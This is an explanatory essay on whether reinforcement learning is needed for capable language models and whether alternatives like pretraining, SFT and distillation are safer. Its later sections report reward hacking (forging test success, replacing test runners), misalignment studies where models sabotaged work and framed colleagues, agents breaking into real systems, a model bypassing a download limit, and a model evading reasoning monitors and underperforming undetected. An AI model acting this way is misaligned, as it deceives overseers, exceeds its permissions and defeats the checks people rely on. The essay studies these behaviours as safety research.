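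When Runwal and colleagues skipped midtraining and applied RL directly, AIME scores stayed near zero for three of the four models they tried. Their choice of problems made this more likely, because they kept mathematics problems that the midtrained Granite model had solved exactly once in 16 attempts. A base model would rarely solve any of those, so GRPO would have little to learn from. Easier problems might have given direct RL a better chance, as they did for Bansal and colleagues.

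The clearest evidence that midtraining changes what RL can do is a result on science questions. Runwal and colleagues midtrained Llama with and without science data, then gave both versions the same RL on mathematics and programming only. On GPQA Diamond, the two versions were 1.5 points apart before RL, and the version with science data was 11 points ahead after it. Adding science problems to the RL stage made a difference of only about 2 points. All the scores before RL were below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so RL may partly have taught the models to answer in the right format. But that can't easily explain why the version with science data gained so much more from the same RL.

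In other experiments, the benefit of midtraining also lasted through RL, though midtraining did not always increase the gain from RL. In *MidTool* (2026), which midtrained models to use software tools, the rewards of the midtrained and ordinary models nearly converged during RL, but the midtrained models still did clearly better on three benchmarks outside the training tasks. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports an average pass@64 of 48.1% after midtraining on data from the model itself followed by RL, compared with 44.2% after RL alone. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a midtrained model kept its two-point lead on SWE-bench Verified through 20 steps of RL, but neither model improved, so the run shows only that RL did not erase the lead.

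A lower loss may not be enough to bring these benefits. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites work on "coverage", the probability that a base model gives to high-quality answers, and describes coverage as a better guide than loss alone to what later training can achieve. A developer could lower the loss by teaching a model more about film reviews and football results, without making it more likely to write a correct proof. The arithmetic word problems and the science data both helped because they gave the model abilities that RL could strengthen.

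It is hard to treat pretraining as a replacement for RL. In the *Front-Loading Reasoning* experiment, better data gave most of its benefit without RL, so pretraining can raise scores by itself. But in the science comparison and the synthetic word problems, the same RL achieved more because pretraining or midtraining had prepared the model for it. A lab that improved its pretraining this way would have more reason to run RL afterwards.

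## What can reinforcement learning do that the alternatives have not?

Better pretraining gives a model more skills for RL to combine, but a model that learns only from text needs text that shows the behaviour. Steven Byrnes expects this limit to matter more as people ask for more ambitious systems. His example is an AI that invents a new kind of company, founds it, and grows it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue over several years without human help. If no one has run that kind of business before, the model has no record to imitate.

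Byrnes raised the example in reply to Roger Dearnaley's *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (2025), which recommended making models safe by pretraining them on many examples of good behaviour. Byrnes objected that a plan to do without RL is of little use if only RL can produce the abilities people want.

### Labelled attempts instead of rewards

Dearnaley answered with a recipe for replacing any RL run:

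1. Take the scoring program that RL would have used and turn it into a test with two outcomes, good enough or not good enough.
2. Run the test over a large collection of recorded attempts at the kind of behaviour wanted.
3. Train the model to predict those attempts, with the labels attached, by ordinary next-token prediction.
4. When using the model, supply the "good enough" label and let it continue.

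This is conditional training. *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes an open training framework that supports a similar method, in which the labels are scores for several qualities. The recipe should also be more stable than some forms of RL. An algorithm that pushes down the probability of failed attempts can do so without limit, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out that dropping the failures gives the objective an upper bound. Dearnaley's recipe keeps the failures but still has an upper bound, because it imitates them under a different label.

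Dearnaley claims that a model trained on the recorded attempts would do everything the RL-trained model does. RL is indispensable only if that claim is false or if nobody can get those attempts without running RL. Byrnes thinks the attempts can't be obtained without it.

Whether the recipe avoids RL depends on who made the attempts. If people or other models made them, the method is imitation, and it works only where such records exist. If the model being trained made them, its weights change according to how its own attempts scored, so the method is a borderline case, like filtered fine-tuning. A single round can't take the model far beyond what it already does occasionally. Repeating the process with new attempts from the updated model can take it further, but that is the main loop of RL with a different update rule.

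Dearnaley nearly concedes this. The one potential advantage he sees in RL is that it moves a model towards new behaviour without anyone having to know the target beforehand. He considers that shift the source of RL's danger, but it is the goal in Byrnes's example.

The company example, though, counts against current RL almost as much as against imitation. Dearnaley notes that RL would need an accurate simulation of a start-up with its staff, customers and competitors, which is about as impractical as a transcript of a founder's every thought. Byrnes answers that Jeff Bezos needed neither, since Amazon was the first company he founded. But Byrnes credits this to a kind of RL inside the human brain that rates ideas as they occur, and GRPO does nothing like that.

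Byrnes also offered a smaller challenge, which was to build a program that beats any human at a chess variant in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares, without RL and with only a few person-years of work. Another commenter solved it in a few lines by proposing to take a chess engine from before 2017, change the rules, and guess new values for the two pieces. The engine's search still works, and Byrnes conceded the point. Search can replace learning when people can write down roughly what a good position looks like. Byrnes suggested a variant of Go instead, which is a better example because nobody has hand-written a comparably good rule for judging Go positions.

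### Exploration over many rounds

Suppose a task has two steps, and a model gets each right once in 1,000 tries. It completes the task about once in a million tries. A learner that masters the first step after one success needs only about 1,000 more tries to get the second step right.

| Procedure | Tries for the first full solution | Tries for the next similar problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, check at the end only | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
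| Fixed weights, keeps a correct first step | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Learner, check at the end only | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Learner, check on each step | 2,000 | 1 |

For five such steps, the learner with a check on each step would need 5,000 tries, while fixed sampling with a check only at the end would need 10¹⁵. Real learners need more than one success to master a step. If they need 100, learning two steps takes about 200,000 tries, while fixed sampling needs 100 million to collect 100 full solutions.

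Much of the efficiency gain comes from recognising a correct first step, which does not depend on RL. A sampler with fixed weights can use the same information by storing the good beginning and continuing from it, but it must repeat the whole search on every new problem. An RL run that scores only the final result gets zero reward until the model happens to succeed completely. In practice, RL improves performance when the reward gives partial credit or when the training set includes easier problems, as it did for the tiny models that Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained on word problems.

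Search followed by distillation can also improve a model repeatedly. The model searches with its weights fixed, is trained on the best results, and then searches again with the improved weights. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, works this way. Its search finds better moves than its network would choose alone, and the network then learns to imitate those moves and to predict who wins. Nearly everyone calls this loop RL, although the imitation step looks like supervised learning.

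Language-model developers run similar loops. *EvolveSearch* (2025) alternates RL with imitation to train an agent that looks up information. After each round of RL, it keeps the high-scoring attempts, favouring those that used the most tools, and fine-tunes the base model on them. The next round starts from this fine-tuned model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) used a reward model to select answers for fine-tuning. It found that repeatedly sampling and fine-tuning was far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the starting checkpoint.

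The loop still needs at least one correct answer to learn from. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) samples several answers to each training example and, at that early stage, leaves out every example for which all the answers were wrong. The model may solve some of these in a later round, but only if what it learned from the easier examples carries over.

A model that learns from its own successful searches falls on the boundary drawn at the start, however many rounds it runs. Using two copies of a model makes the classification harder. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), an RL-trained version of a model writes worked reasoning, and the developers filter it with the same check that RL used. They then fine-tune a clean pretrained checkpoint on the reasoning that passes. This last step is distillation because the checkpoint never made a scored attempt, although the search behind it was RL.

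Tomihari and Sato's self-distillation is not RL because no outside check selects the answers. For the same reason, it probably can't improve a model much. Repeating it would make likely text more likely, without favoring a rare correct step over a rare mistake.

### Agents trained by imitation

The published results for mid-sized open models don't show a clear advantage for RL on long tasks with tools, although RL should do better there because successes are rare and an imitator's errors can compound over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) lists 62.4% for OpenSWE-32B, which had only SFT. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports 61.4% for its own model of the same size after RL. The midtrained model in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reached 64.5% before any RL.

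A few agents share a starting model, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer. These figures come from *SWE-Master* and *SWE-Lego* (2026).

| Starting model | Agent | Further training | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | SA-SWE-32B | RL | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | SWE-Lego | SFT | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | FrogBoss-32B | SFT, then RL | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Base | Kimi-Dev-72B | SFT, then RL | 48.6% |
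| Qwen2.5-72B-Base | daVinci-Dev-72B | Midtraining, then SFT | 58.5% |

Different teams built these agents with different data, and not all of them used the same software to run the model, so the gaps can't be attributed to the training method. Alibaba had also already trained Qwen3-32B with RL. The daVinci-Dev model started from a true base model, so its score is better evidence that midtraining and SFT can improve a model substantially without training the student with RL.

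SFT results usually have the problem that the training data comes from stronger models. *SWE-Lego* describes SFT as a way to distil stronger software agents. *SWE-Next* (2026) gets its 3,700 demonstrations from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. In *Harness-Search* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B learned from only 1,132 responses by GPT-5.5 and beat Harness-1, a search agent trained with SFT and RL, on every reported metric. The harnesses also differ in that comparison, since the model in *Harness-Search* works inside a system of cooperating agents that raises its scores before any training.

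Two studies that used the same training examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning had conflicting results. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, to call software tools. On test questions from the same dataset as the training data, SFT did best in 15 of 18 settings, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did best in two. On other datasets, GRPO did best in 29 of 54 settings, but its average lead over SFT was less than a point.

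The SFT in that study used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. Laskar and colleagues also tried SFT on all the weights of a 4-billion-weight model, and it scored 2 to 3 points below GRPO on all three datasets. The way developers run SFT can therefore determine which method scores higher. The test also suits imitation, because an answer counts only if it matches a reference call, and SFT trains on such calls. GRPO used much more compute per example. Most of the tasks needed at most a few calls, so the study is weak evidence about longer tasks.

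*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) tested tool use over several steps, and RL beat SFT in 11 of 12 comparisons. On τ²-bench, which tests agents in long exchanges with a simulated customer, SFT made three of four models worse, one of them by 14.3 points, while RL improved all four by 3.5 to 6.8 points. Copying ready-made transcripts may have damaged the models' ability to respond to what actually happens, which would fit the theory of compounding errors. But the demonstrations were synthetic, and better ones might have done less harm.

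### One model before and after reinforcement learning

In *T1*, the closest comparison on long tasks, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) follow a single model through both stages. They started from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion weights and uses 10 billion of them for each token. They call it the base model, but it appears to be Alibaba's finished release. They took a version fine-tuned on filtered attempts and trained it with PPO on 15,000 synthetic terminal tasks, none of them from the benchmarks.

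| Benchmark | Start | After SFT | After RL | SFT's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% | 28% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% | 46% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal Bench (average partial credit) | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 | 52% |

Yang and colleagues stress the first row, where RL supplied almost three quarters of the gain, but it supplied about half on the two harder benchmarks. Within Terminal-Bench 2.1, RL also added less on harder tasks. SFT raised the success rate on medium tasks from 56% to 58%, and RL then raised it to 78%. On hard tasks, SFT raised it from 20% to 30%, and RL then raised it to only 33%. The hard group is small, but one would expect RL to add more on harder tasks if its main strength were finding solutions that imitation can't reach.

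The reward mattered a great deal. An earlier run used pass/fail scores and started directly from Alibaba's model, without SFT. It peaked at 47.2%, below SFT alone. The later runs gave credit for every test that an attempt passed:

reward = number of tests passed / 20

This is the partial credit that the two-step example needs. The later runs also had a better starting point, different tasks and a pretrained value network, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the reward.

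Some of RL's gain came from the model working longer on each task. The final model took 94 turns per task on average, compared with 32 after SFT, and on six tasks it failed, it ran for 164 to 473 turns before timing out. The paper gives the turn limit as 60 in one place and 500 in another, so it is hard to know how many turns each version was allowed. The 64.0% score comes from the best checkpoint tested during training, and most of the earlier ones scored between 55% and 57%.

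The SFT stage could probably have been better, too. The K2 Team's 32-billion-weight model, with no RL of its own, came within two points of T1 on the same benchmark, although the two teams' test conditions may differ. *T1* shows most clearly that RL can add a lot to a model after a modest round of imitation, without a stronger agent to copy.

There appears to be no direct comparison of SFT and RL at the frontier. A developer would have to give one copy of a frontier base model the best available SFT and another copy RL, then test both on long tasks. The demonstrations would have to come from people or from models trained without RL. The leading commercial agents have all had RL, so their scores don't measure how well they would perform without it. Even finished agents are difficult to compare, because scores vary with the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the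 harness used for T1 and 70.1% in Anthropic's own.

### Learning on the job

A founder also learns for years while working. Byrnes argues separately, in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, that a language model can't in practice learn to do this by imitating a person. A person's brain changes as they learn, but the model's weights are frozen in use, so its temporary activations alone would have to reproduce the effect of millions of learning steps. He adds that this doesn't rule out language models reaching superintelligence.

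Byrnes illustrates the point with a thought experiment, which nobody has run in practice. He imagines a model trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and the model has a limited number of layers in which to build one idea on another before it must write the next token. Its notes wouldn't help, because it would have to make sense of them from scratch each time.

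The main reply in the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* is that a model could work out an idea slowly, write notes on it in a form it can easily read, and build on them. The commenter also thinks that AI research may need few concepts as deep as linear algebra, since so much of the groundwork is already in the training data. RL might teach a model to write such notes, but he expects this to be inefficient.

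If Byrnes is right that frozen weights are the problem, current RL-trained models share it, because their weights are also frozen once training ends. His argument therefore supports learning during use more strongly than it supports RL over imitation. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes one way to keep updating the weights without a reward, using self-distillation with an expert demonstration as the hint. This works for skills that somebody can demonstrate, but nobody can yet demonstrate how to run a new kind of business.

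### Agents that predict the best action

One proposal would replace the reward. Developers would train a model on text and then on general questions and answers. To act, the system would give the model a description of the situation and the user's values. The model would predict which action people will judge best in hindsight, and the system would carry it out. The aim is to remove the incentive to raise a measured score by illegitimate means.

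The author expects such an agent to match RL's main strengths. It would exceed human knowledge by training on questions whose answers become known later, such as the temperature in four months' time. It would learn what a task requires by adjusting its weights to each question before answering, and it would keep learning from its own experience. The author admits that the last two abilities are not publicly solved, and only outlines how to adjust the weights. The proposal reports no experiment, so its claim to match RL's performance is a conjecture.

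The proposal includes a test for whether a training method produces models that only predict events or also steer them to make their predictions come true. Someone asks the model whether the next card they put on the table will be a heart, and tells it that they will put down the queen of hearts if it answers "yes" and a random card if it answers "no". "Yes" is certain to be right, and "no" is right 75% of the time (the proposal mistakenly says 25%). A model that steers should say "yes", and the author expects a model that only predicts to say "no".

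But a mere predictor may also say "yes". If it expects to answer "yes" with probability q, then

probability of a heart = q + (1 − q)/4

which is above one half whenever q is above one third. A model with no idea what it will say would use q = 0.5, get 62.5%, and answer "yes". The proposal recognises that such a model could behave like one that steers, and suggests extra training examples for situations where the answer affects the outcome. Earlier versions of the model and a human reviewer would vet those examples.

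For new kinds of work, the proposal has the same difficulty as Dearnaley's recipe. The training data can't include hindsight judgements of actions that nobody has taken, so the agent must either generalise from other situations or act and learn from the result. Under the proposal, people or an earlier model would decide after the agent acts what the best action would have been, and that would be added to the training data. The agent learns by imitation if the judges can name a better action, but if they can only say that its business plan failed, they are giving it a score, as in reinforcement learning.

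## Would progress without reinforcement learning be safer?

The proposal for agents that predict the best action gives up the reward to improve safety, and many people who hope for progress outside RL have the same motive. They argue that RL strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score, including behaviour nobody wanted, while a model that learns by imitation also learns how people go about a task. Critics reply that the danger comes from capability itself, or from badly designed scores, and would remain if a model reached the same ability without RL. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test parts of this dispute, but none compares RL and non-RL models of equal capability.

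### How a reward selects shortcuts

Chris Leong (2024) asked on the forum LessWrong, *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* In one reply, a user called porby described a two-legged robot that has to climb a mountain 15 kilometres away. If the only reward comes at the summit, any way of getting there counts, including a fault in the physics simulation that throws the robot across the map. If the reward depends on the details of every step, the robot has little choice but to walk. Training it on recordings of a walking robot would constrain it similarly. Porby argues that the risk depends on how much room training leaves for unintended solutions, and that RL makes it easy to leave a lot.

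Programming tasks leave such room whenever a program can pass the tests without doing the job, for instance by exiting with the code for success before any test has run. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Korbak and colleagues' formula for the optimum of penalised RL shows how much more common a rare exploit can become. Suppose the checker gives a score of 1 to honest solutions and exploits alike and 0 to failures, and β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model, is 0.2. The formula then multiplies the base model's probability of each passing attempt by e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much as that of a failing one.

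| Task | Stage | Honest solution | Exploit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Before RL | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Moderate | After RL | 75.4% | 15.1% | 9.5% |
| Hard | Before RL | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Hard | After RL | 5.7% | 56.6% | 37.7% |

On the hard task, the exploit comes to dominate because honest solutions are so rare. A real GRPO run could produce even more cheating than the formula predicts, because a trick that works everywhere earns reward on every problem, while each honest solution works on only one. The penalty for drifting from the original model offers little protection, since it mostly keeps the text natural, and natural-sounding text can still lead to a cheat.

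Dearnaley bases his case for pretraining on this contrast. In RL, the learner's own attempts determine what the rater sees, so training can find and exploit the rater's errors wherever they are. In supervised training the examples are fixed, and whoever filters them only has to judge those examples correctly. If 1% of the examples show bad behaviour, he expects about 1% bad behaviour from the model, with no pressure for that share to grow. He thinks even 90% reliability might be enough if several runs check each other. If their errors were independent, a majority of five such runs would be right 99.1% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, though, so the real figure would be lower. Even a 1% chance of error at each step also adds up over a long task.

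The essay *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, from the end of 2024, argues more broadly that the two kinds of training encourage different behavior. On this view, a pure language model learns to mimic text by people, so its training does little to push it past human ability. It isn't trained to plan beyond the next token, so its training also does little to encourage strategic deception. RL on hard problems rewards planning, along with anything in the written reasoning that improves the final answer, whether or not a person can follow it. The essay objects only to RL meant to make the underlying model more capable. It accepts light RL that makes a model more helpful and software that combines many calls to a language model. By that standard, better sampling and better harnesses would be fine.

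Training a model to imitate human text may not limit it to human-level ability. For example, a web page might list large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who made it picked the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is much harder. Pretraining may never teach a model to do this, but the objective rewards abilities that the people who wrote the text did not need.

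### Training on tasks that models mostly fail

*We need to RL less*, an essay from August 2026, attributes the reward hacking of recent models to the difficulty of their training tasks. It quotes the writer 1a3orn, who says that developers get the most from tasks a model would probably fail in one try but pass within 64. 1a3orn links this to research at Anthropic, which found internal activity resembling desperation in a model that kept failing its tests. That activity made the model more likely to sidestep the tests. The essay infers that models spend much of their RL training in this state and learn to care only about passing. It proposes training on tasks that a model passes about once in four tries.

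The desperation account is a conjecture about training runs that nobody outside the laboratories has seen. But the essay's conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the hard task in the table has the same problem even when no emotions are involved.

It is unclear how much capability the remedy would sacrifice. One commenter asked what would make up for the loss. Another had asked Anthropic's Fable model to find out how a mechanic in a video game worked. Nobody had explained it online, so the model worked around a download limit, fetched 84 megabytes of decompiled source code and read it until it found the answer. The commenter called that drive to finish a task incredible and doubted that people would give it up. The essay's only answer is that a model that hacks less might be useful enough to make up for the loss, and its writer admits not knowing whether that is true.

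GRPO's arithmetic suggests that using easier tasks might be less of a drawback than these commenters fear. GRPO needs each group of attempts to include both passes and failures. In groups of eight, this happens 90% of the time for a task with a 25% success rate, but only 11% of the time for a task with a 1.5% success rate. Easier tasks therefore waste far fewer attempts, although a success on one may teach the model less. Nobody has measured how much capability or misalignment easier tasks produce relative to harder ones, but a third commenter illustrated the tradeoff with invented numbers. If each easier task gave a tenth of the capability but a hundredth of the misalignment, ten times as many of them would produce the same capability with a tenth of the misalignment.

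### Which kind of reinforcement learning, and at what cost

The most detailed reply to Leong came from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He expects that a developer who avoids RL would need a much smarter model to get the same usefulness, and he thinks much of the risk grows as models get smarter. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training improved models about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute would have, which roughly indicates how much more pretraining would be needed to replace it. A model given that extra pretraining would know more about everything, including subjects the user never needed.

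Greenblatt would rather cut two kinds of RL. One teaches strategies that people don't understand and would not have thought of. The other scores only outcomes, using a check that the model can exploit and often does. He is much less worried about RL in which a person reads the whole attempt and rates how good it looks, although that can teach a model to flatter. He suspects developers will do too little of this safer RL, because it takes a lot of skilled human work and making the model larger is easier.

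Fine-tuning on filtered attempts shows why the checker can matter more than whether a method is called RL. In the table's hard task, exploits make up 91% of the attempts that pass, so a model fine-tuned on the passing attempts is trained mostly on exploits. Using the same checker to choose the best of several answers also selects exploits, without any training. Power sampling uses no checker, so it would not select exploits this way, but it would keep an exploit that was already likely under the base model.

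In the discussion below *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, its writer rejects Greenblatt's comparison, arguing that nobody should hold capability fixed because the first priority is to stay below a dangerous level. On this view, if avoiding RL leaves AI weaker, that is a benefit. The argument is consistent, but it means the safety comes from AI being weaker. A developer could get the same result by stopping any kind of training early, and anyone who later wanted a more capable model could add RL.

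The link between RL and goal-directedness is also weaker when we compare systems of equal capability. Among today's models the two go together, because RL trains models to achieve an outcome, while pretraining trains them to continue a text. But a system that can do original research has to choose actions for their consequences and try something else when its first plan fails. If two systems can both do that, we can infer little about which is goal-directed from the fact that only one was trained with RL.

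One reply to this distinguishes being able to pursue goals from having the same goal in every situation. A capable AI researcher needs the first, but it might work on whatever problem it is given and have no goal once it is finished. A sceptic would answer that long projects push a system towards consistency, just as someone who drops their work whenever they see ice cream will notice that they get less done and try to change. No experiment so far has measured whether RL pushes a model from the ability to pursue goals towards a single constant goal faster than imitation does, at equal ability.

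Seth Herd, who also answered Leong, objected that "safer" means nothing until someone names the alternative. One commenter remarked that a developer can train a model with RL and then train a second model to imitate it, and that it is hard to see why the imitator would be any safer. This remark applies to most of the alternatives in use.

### Does reward hacking spread?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It gave agents the same tasks with software tools, in the same environment and harness, and counted how often they exploited the scoring. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on SFT, did so in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL straight from the same base model, did so in 13.9%.

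Besides the difference in RL, R1-Zero also lacked the supervised training that taught V3 how an assistant behaves, which may explain some of the gap. It had also learned to reason at length, which could help it find exploits. The benchmark's researchers call the result strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of one variable, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, calls it only suggestive. The benchmark found gaps in the same direction between OpenAI's GPT-4o, which exploited 0.9% of tasks, and o1, at 6.8%, and between Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 4.6%, but those pairs differ in more ways than the DeepSeek pair.

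*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three Qwen models with SFT on filtered synthetic data, then with RL in an environment with a check they could exploit. The researchers then looked for exploits on HumanEval, which was not part of the training. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's exploit rate rose from 4% before training to 41% after RL. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3% after SFT and reached 17% after RL. Both stages raised the rate overall, so filtering did not make SFT harmless, but RL clearly made the problem worse.

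A model that games tests is a nuisance. It would be much more serious if learning to do so also made the model hostile in other situations. Anthropic reported exactly that in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe its design and their attempt to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's procedure had three steps:

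1. Tell a model about several exploits, either in its prompt or by training it further on synthetic documents that describe them.
2. Run RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, where those exploits pass the tests.
3. Once the model has learned to use them, test it on unrelated situations.

Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic found strong and consistent misalignment on all its tests. The model cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to share its trainers' aims. Anthropic could reduce the misalignment by preventing the exploits, by adding more varied safety training with RL, or by telling the model during training that the exploits were acceptable. The last remedy is informative because it leaves the RL and the exploits in place and changes only what they imply about the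 model's character.

Golechha and colleagues repeated the procedure with open models and three exploits. For the synthetic-document version, they wrote about 70,000 documents and trained each model on them before the RL. The two Olmo models learned to hack, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The averages below cover six tests of misalignment, including one in which the model has a chance to frame a colleague.

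| Model and run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the misalignment comes from a single test. Without it, the first run's average would fall from 12.8% to 2.4%. As a control, the team ran identical RL with the exploits disabled. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control, but the difference was less certain for the most misaligned 7B run, because its control had also become slightly more misaligned. In two of the four models, training on documents about exploits raised misalignment before any RL, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model.

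Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, with RL on a varied set of exploitable coding environments, letting them find the exploits themselves. When the researchers built tests that GPT-OSS could not overwrite, it replaced the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success. The hacking carried over to some new environments, including a chess test in which a model can cheat. Yet both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, apart from a weakness that Kimi already had before training. Even ordering the model never to hack, so that it had to disobey to earn its reward, did not make it misaligned elsewhere.

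These results are consistent if reward hacking is easy to teach with RL but its spread depends on something else. The synthetic documents may enable that spread by presenting reward hacking as a trait of a certain sort of character. Yudelson and Ivanov consider this possible, but they also warn that their RL may have been too short or too weak, and nearly all their environments involved software. Anthropic's environments were presumably more realistic than either group's.

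Frontier systems have also caused harm outside such experiments. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after one incident. *We need to RL less* treats these break-ins as signs of too much RL. No model without RL faced the same tests with the same tools, so the break-ins cannot show how much RL contributed.

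### Is the reasoning still readable?

One argument for RL is that it made models reason in writing. A standard model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, so it has to write out longer calculations, which a person or a monitoring program can read. In the discussion of *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, one commenter therefore argued that if two models are equally capable, a weaker text generator with RL-trained reasoning is safer than a stronger one that reasons internally. The commenter agreed that RL makes any particular model riskier.

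The essay's writer replied that hidden computation produces every token in either case. RL rewards whatever text leads to the right answer, so it could teach a model to hide information in reasoning that looks ordinary. The commenter thought developers could counter this by occasionally paraphrasing the reasoning, which would break a hidden code, or by leaving the final answer to a separate model.

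This argument favours written reasoning more than RL. It counts against progress through pretraining alone, which would increase what a model can do in a single forward pass. But a student model trained to imitate worked solutions also reasons in text, and ordinary SFT does not reward it for hiding anything.

Evidence from frontier models is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks it had been told to carry out. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* reports that merely mentioning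 a monitor could make Astra shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

Most of these tests instructed the model to evade, so they measure its ability to evade more than its tendency to do so. In a simulation of over 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less would receive fewer of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the alignment results show.

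RL may have caused the decline, but there are other explanations. One, described by Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, is that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which the model passes information through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. This saves computing power and lets more of the reasoning happen out of sight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had limited its use of recurrent depth to keep the reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote the paper on KL penalties and now works at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the models becoming more intelligent.

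If Korbak is right, an equally intelligent model trained some other way might be just as hard to read. Comparing Astra and Sol can't test this, because OpenAI used RL to train both to reason.

Smaller experiments do show that the details of RL affect how honest the reasoning is. Golechha and colleagues found that a KL penalty led a model to use exploits while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, the model's reasoning described the exploit openly, but the model was also more misaligned on the other tests. Yudelson and Ivanov used no penalty, and their GPT-OSS model often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. One plausible explanation is that the penalty pulls the wording back towards that of the starting model, which rarely wrote about cheating, while the reward still reinforces cheating. Golechha and colleagues suggest instead that the model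 has memorised the exploit and can use it without reasoning about it. Under either explanation, a penalty that developers add to keep RL under control can make cheating harder for a monitor to detect.

### Harm from imitation

Supervised training can produce broad misalignment without any reward. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that humans should be enslaved. Training on bad advice in other fields has the same effect, whether through SFT or through RL with a grader that rewards such advice. SFT of this kind made both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models broadly misaligned, although RL on exploitable tasks had not.

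This is hard to reconcile with Dearnaley's expectation that a model reproduces the distribution it trains on. The insecure code contained no opinions about humanity. The model apparently inferred from the examples what character it was playing and applied that character everywhere. A filter that only looks for malicious advice would have let all the examples through.

Reward hacking can spread by imitation too. In work that Yudelson and Ivanov describe, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on toy conversations in which an assistant gamed its instructions. The models then did the same in new and more realistic tasks, and some became misaligned in other ways. This matters for distillation because most of the successful students in the published comparisons learned from teachers that had been through RL. A developer can discard solutions with visible exploits, but the remaining solutions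 may still reflect the teacher's habits, such as its choice of approach or its readiness to take a shortcut. On-policy distillation copies the teacher's preferences at every token, so the developer has even less room to keep good habits and drop bad ones. It is accurate to call such a student a non-RL model based on its own training, but the label is little help in predicting how it will behave.

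Ordinary SFT can also weaken a model's existing safety training. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) notes that this happens even with harmless training data. In the paper's tests on five sets of adversarial requests, RLVR on mathematics and code preserved the models' safeguards and sometimes improved them. The formula for penalised RL gives one reason. If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, the optimum leaves the base model's probabilities for that prompt unchanged, and a mathematics checker would not reward one answer to a request for a weapon over another. SFT has no equivalent restraint, although with either method, training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on another because both use the same weights.

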